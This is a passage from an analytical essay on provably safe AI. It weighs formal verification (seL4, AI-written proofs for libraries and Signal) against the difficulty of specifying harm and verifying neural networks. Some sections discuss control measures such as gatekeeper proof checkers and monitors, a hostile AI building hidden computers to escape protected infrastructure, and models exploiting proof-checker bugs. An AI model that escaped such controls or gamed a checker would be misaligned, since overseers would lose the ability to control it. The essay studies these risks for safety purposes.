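for every state s, program p and address a: p can read a in s ⟹ p has permission to read a in s

A rule for the DNA synthesiser in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan might be:

for every sequence d: the machine makes d ⟹ d harms nobody

Both rules have the same logical form. The seL4 team had already defined everything the first rule refers to. States, programs, addresses and permissions are all data structures in the kernel's model. The phrase "harms nobody" in the second rule has no such definition. A sequence might encode a virus, or someone might insert it into a human cell. Defining harm would require a model of how viruses enter cells, how the immune system responds and how the effects differ between people.

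Dickson compares this task with the state of biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating the body would also require data about its starting condition. In 2024, a team at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

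Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving a sequence safe would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using formal verification alongside other methods but objects to exaggerated claims about it.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list L of sequences, and the proof would cover a simpler rule:

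for every sequence d: the machine makes d ⟹ d is on L

This reply works because the new rule is as precise as the one about memory. But making it means conceding the critics' main point, because the board, rather than the proof, now determines what is harmful. The board can make mistakes, and it must review every new sequence that a researcher wants. The stronger claim that the critics dispute appears in the 2023 paper, which says that an AI for biochemical design would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

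Even under the simpler rule, a buyer must establish that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. Dickson expects this to require continuous inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on tamper-resistant hardware, but any proof that hardware resists tampering needs a model of what an attacker can physically do to it.

### What a guarantee about a model is worth

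Omohundro also disputes the claim that proofs cannot apply to the physical world. He says physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary life, and engineers have reliable models built on them. A proof also doesn't always require a simulation. For example, a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k follows the law of motion m·d²x/dt² = −kx, so its energy E = ½m(dx/dt)² + ½kx² never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

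The example shows that some physical guarantees can last indefinitely if the model is right. The proof is short because a spring has a simple conserved quantity that limits exactly what people want to limit. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for an infection or a society, and knowing the laws of physics does not provide one.

Bridges support Omohundro's argument better. Engineers have rules for building safe bridges, and a proof assistant could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI follows them. Engineers trust these rules because of experiments and long use. Murray and van Oorschot observe that nobody describes a bridge as "proved" safe, although engineers use mathematics to design it. Provably safe AI could work the same way in any field with well-tested rules. It is less useful against a new pathogen or a new kind of AI, for which there are no such rules.

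Dalrymple and colleagues plan for uncertainty about the world. Their framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI's output meets the specification within the model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying particular threats directly.

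Defenders of the framework answer that a model can be useful without being exact. It must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it can leave much undecided. For example, if equipment is safe at every temperature below 50 degrees, the model only has to rule out temperatures of 50 or above. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. They can then prove repeatedly that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next few steps, instead of proving that the AI's plan stays safe for years.

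The defenders apply the same idea to viruses. They would test each protein that a sequence encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would err on the side of caution and wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It answers Dickson's point about simulating whole bodies because it doesn't require such a simulation, although the defenders admit that the test is beyond present methods. It also checks only whether something can enter a human cell by itself, not whether it is harmless, so it would miss a toxin that acts from outside cells or a virus that destroys crops.

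A cautious model can allow for uncertainty in the variables it includes, but not for a variable its makers never thought of. seL4's model of the Arm processor had no flag for indivisible updates, and no margin of error on its other variables would have revealed the leak. Monitoring helps only if it measures something the omission affects. The risk of such omissions is the critics' best-supported objection, because one has already occurred in a system much simpler than a human body. A guarantee about a model is only as reliable as the evidence that the model omits nothing important, and that evidence has to come from observation.

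### Proofs about an AI's surroundings

The AI itself is also hard to verify. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion numerical weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the weights as real numbers would simplify the mathematics but give irrelevant results, because computers round. With real numbers, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 1, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it equals 0.

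Omohundro agrees that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes using a small proof checker, which he calls a "gatekeeper", to screen the AI's actions instead. This avoids having to verify the weights, but someone still has to write the specification.

A participant in the exchange between Dickson and Omohundro showed how hard it is to prove a program harmless, even when only software is involved. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because a request that looks innocent could cause harm through a fault in code the programmer has never seen. To rule out all such harm, the programmer would need a description of every system the program might affect. seL4's proofs are of the first kind,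 since they show that programs cannot corrupt the kernel. They don't limit what a program may do with the access it legitimately has, such as sending a damaging message over a network connection.

Omohundro's answer is to protect the infrastructure first. If engineers prove that a database handles every possible request safely, they don't have to prove anything about the programs that send the requests. seL4 already treats user programs this way. The answer is convincing for systems that engineers can rebuild, but not for the human body or mind, which nobody can redesign to be provably resistant to viruses or manipulation. Defenders of the approach accept part of this limit and don't expect their framework to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

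Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would keep to AI that only answers questions or writes verified tools. He argues that machine learning will remain better than explicit software at some tasks, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro believes that an AI restricted to formal problems and proved solutions could do everything people need, but this requires people to be able to state everything they need as a formal problem, which raises the specification gap again.

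Protected infrastructure would still limit what such an agent could do, as long as the agent had to use it. Another participant suggested that a hostile AI might build its own computers and factories somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His long-term plan requires every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is greatest before that infrastructure exists.

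## Whether cost and scale still count against it

Even when people can state exactly what a program should do, proving that it does so used to take too much work for most software. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years and wrote some 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify a kernel of 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. CompCert's proofs were about eight times the size of its code. Critics doubted that the method could work for software of ordinary size. Advocates of provably safe AI replied that AI would write the proofs, a claim that the results of 2026 tested.

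### The cost of proof by hand

At seL4's rate, ten million lines of code would take:

10,000,000 × 20 ÷ 8,700 ≈ 23,000 person-years

Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Three hundred of them would need about 77 years to verify 10 million lines of code, and four times as long to verify the Linux kernel, which has around 40 million.

The rate is too high in one respect, because about nine of the 20 person-years went into proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Counting only the 11 spent on the kernel itself reduces the total to about 12,600 person-years. But both totals are based on effort growing in proportion to size, and for a kernel it probably grows faster, because every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with ten times as many operations and ten times as many invariants has a hundred times as many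 pairs to check. If effort grew with the square of size, ten million lines would take about 26 million person-years.

Programs whose parts hardly affect one another avoid most of that growth. EverCrypt, a library of cryptographic routines described in Microsoft's *Project Everest*, has 41,000 lines of verified C and assembly code and took about three person-years without help from language models. That is nearly 14,000 lines per person-year, compared with 435 for seL4. Cryptographic routines are easier to verify than a kernel because they are mostly self-contained calculations, but the comparison shows that seL4's rate does not apply to all verified software.

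Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argued in December 2025 that the obstacle was economic, because for most systems bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. This is partly because users rather than developers pay for the bugs. He predicted that AI would make proofs cheap enough to reverse this. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but it does little damage here because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

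Early evidence supported him. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) reported that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The 39,000-line development took 27 working days with Claude, Anthropic's language model, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. Microsoft researchers produced proofs faster on easier material. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that they used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof.

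### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A much larger result came in October. Many open-source developers test their libraries by fuzzing, which means running a small test program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. The general form was:

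for every input x smaller than 64 MB: the test program, run on x, ends normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks programmers put in their own code). A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits.

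In a few weeks, Claude proved this for 239 test programs, which exercise 123 libraries, and the kernel of Rocq checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Proofs are still long, at about 33 lines per instruction, but their length matters much less when AI writes them. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure exaggerates the saving, because a proof about individual machine instructions needs many repetitive lines, but even a hundredth of it would be far beyond any human team.

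The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched the bugs it found, so some of the theorems are about the patched code. It could not prove every target correct.

The absence of crashes is a much weaker property than seL4's functional correctness, which implies it among other things. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would never crash, so it would pass. Functional correctness rules out such a decoder because the specification defines which picture each file should produce. The new proofs also cover a library only as the test program uses it, so they guarantee nothing for an application that calls the same functions in a different order.

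In two other ways, the project went further than seL4 did in 2009. It proved properties of compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also dealt with libraries whose developers had never planned for verification, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against. The earlier objection that verification works only for software designed for it is now much weaker, at least for simple properties.

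The theorems hold in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread (a single sequence of instructions). They do not cover faulty hardware or programs that load shared libraries as they run. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, that most people use the verified libraries under other conditions. Their computers have x86 or Arm processors, and their programs use glibc, the usual C library on Linux, rather than musl, the simpler one used in the proofs.

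Work by Leip's team at the security company Zellic, with the company V12, shows how much harder verification is in the usual setting of glibc on x86. The function that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, while the version that glibc chose for the team's x86 processor has 316, including 45 jumps. Even so, the team began in mid-September and by 30 October, about six weeks later, had published a proof about a complete run of one small x86 program built with glibc. The result is narrow because the proof assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine and allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

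Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. It wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. The developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases and differed in about 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases, but the developers needed testing to measure how closely the verified interpreter matched the Python that people use.

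### Signal's machine code

In November, Google DeepMind proved properties closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified part of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The properties they proved include forward secrecy (an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages), post-compromise security (a conversation can become secret again after a break-in) and authentication (an attacker cannot pose as one of the two parties).

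An AI agent, guided by people, first wrote the specification in Lean. The team then combined it with a formal model of the 64-bit Arm instruction set. Finally, a group of AI agents searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification. This division of labour is very close to the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023.

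Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say only "over three million" in the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

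Some of the proofs are symbolic. They treat encryption as a lock that nobody can open without the key, and show that no sequence of messages defeats the protocol. Others are computational. They treat messages as strings of bits and put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Neither kind covers the whole app. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified a small program built around libsignal for conversations between two people.

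| Work | Property proved | Code covered | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | full functional correctness | most of a kernel's 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | no crashes, memory errors or failed assertions | RISC-V machine code of 239 test programs | about 180 million |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) | secrecy and authentication of messages | Arm machine code for two-person conversations | about 6.5 million |

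Neither AI project proved full functional correctness for a system like seL4, in which every operation can affect shared data. Human experts were still extending seL4's own proofs in 2026. Even so, the figure of 23,000 person-years no longer reflects how much human labour verification requires, because machines now do most of the work for the properties in the table.

### Specifications and machine models

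Kleppmann expected specification to become the hard part, because someone still has to decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. He thought this was a good trade, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. In the 2026 projects it was quicker still, because much of the specification already existed in some form, whereas most applications have nothing comparable. The fuzz tests defined what counted as a failure, a published standard defined zlib, and cryptographers had spent decades defining forward secrecy.

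A specification can also be too weak without looking wrong. Suppose an AI proves the following about a function that sorts lists, and names the theorem `sort_correct`:

for every list l: sort(l) is in ascending order

If the theorem says only that the output of sort(l) is in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also say that sort(l) contains the same items as l. The proof checker cannot detect the omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid. A person has to read the statement and think about what is missing.

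*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that when someone called seL4 or CompCert verified, others had good reasons to assume that the theorem was substantial. The authors' reputations depended on it, reviewers had examined it, and other researchers had built on the result. Even then, bugs turned up. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which is far more than those reviewers can read. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof assumes.

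Keles also argues that a single mistake in a definition or a processor model can undermine a whole proof, because the proof makes a claim about every case, whereas a bug report concerns one case that anyone can reproduce. Verifying machine code helps, because the compiler no longer has to be trusted and one processor model works for programs in many languages. But he still considers the remaining trusted part, which includes models of the processor and of Linux, to be huge.

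Leip is more optimistic about the same components. A processor model takes a lot of work to check, but people can check it once and use it for thousands of programs. This argument is weaker for specifications, since each program needs its own. If a reviewer could read 100 trusted lines an hour, the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs would take about 260 hours, or six to seven working weeks. That is little work for an app with many millions of users, but few programs would justify it.

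The proof checker also needs scrutiny. The critical bugs already found in Rocq suggest that an invalid proof can get past a checker, although Kleppmann calls this virtually impossible. A model that makes millions of attempts may find a bug that no person would. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool for validating them is becoming standard.

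How much of this matters depends on the purpose of the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. A flawed specification does little harm when the aim is to find bugs, because each bug is real whether or not the specification is complete. But Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say that such a run does not prove the code correct. Provably safe AI needs that proof, and therefore the human judgement that AI has not yet made cheap.

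### Neural networks

All of these results concern ordinary code. The program that runs a neural network is also ordinary code, and it is fairly simple. It multiplies the input by the network's weights, applies a fixed function to the results and repeats this layer by layer. Existing methods could probably prove that such a program never crashes and calculates exactly what the weights prescribe. Such a proof would not show whether the network's answers are safe, because the weights would be the specification.

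To prove something about the answers, a verifier has to reason about the weights. A tiny network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two internal units that replace negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

A quick method considers each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but imprecise, because the two units can never be positive together and the real maximum is 1. To prove that, the verifier has to check each possible combination of on and off units. Two units give at most four combinations, but 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

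Good tools avoid examining most of the combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks of 300 units that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. One theorem limited the network's score for a particular piece of advice whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically for a narrower property called local robustness:

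for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel: the network gives x′ the same label as x

The theorem covers only small changes to one image. It does not show that the image's label is right, and each new image needs its own proof. Language models are far larger, and they also lack an exact property to prove. The image theorem relies on an exact condition, that each pixel changes by at most ε, but nobody has an exact condition for a harmful answer.

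Cheaper proofs do not remove this difficulty, because the AI provers of 2026 worked on code that people had organised. A library consists of functions and loops, each written for a purpose, and a proof can deal with them one at a time. A network's weights are not divided this way, so someone first has to discover what the parts do, which is the task of mechanistic interpretability.

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the Anthropic–Theorem proofs, had earlier studied how such discoveries could shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they and their colleagues trained very small language-model-style networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower limits on how often the networks were right. The simplest proof checks every input, which means about 16.8 million cases for four numbers from 0 to 63, and each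 further number multiplies the total by 64. Understanding how the network finds the largest number allows a much shorter proof. But the explanations were never complete, so the proofs had to allow for the worst case in whatever was left out. These allowances add up from one step to the next and lower the accuracy that can be proved.

For the networks that companies deploy, explanations are much less complete. Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it was moving away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey writes in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already has monitors based on this method, but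 the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is a problem for the plan to extract a network's algorithms and turn them into verified code, which needs the complete account. A readable summary of what a network is doing may alert a person to a problem, but a proof cannot use it as a premise unless someone also proves it accurate. One team's change of priorities does not show that extraction is impossible, and better AI may make it easier, as it has with proofs. In the meantime, an AI can write a program from scratch and prove it correct, as Claude did with the Python interpreter. That works when people can specify the task, but they turned to neural networks for recognising faces and holding conversations largely because they could not specify those tasks.
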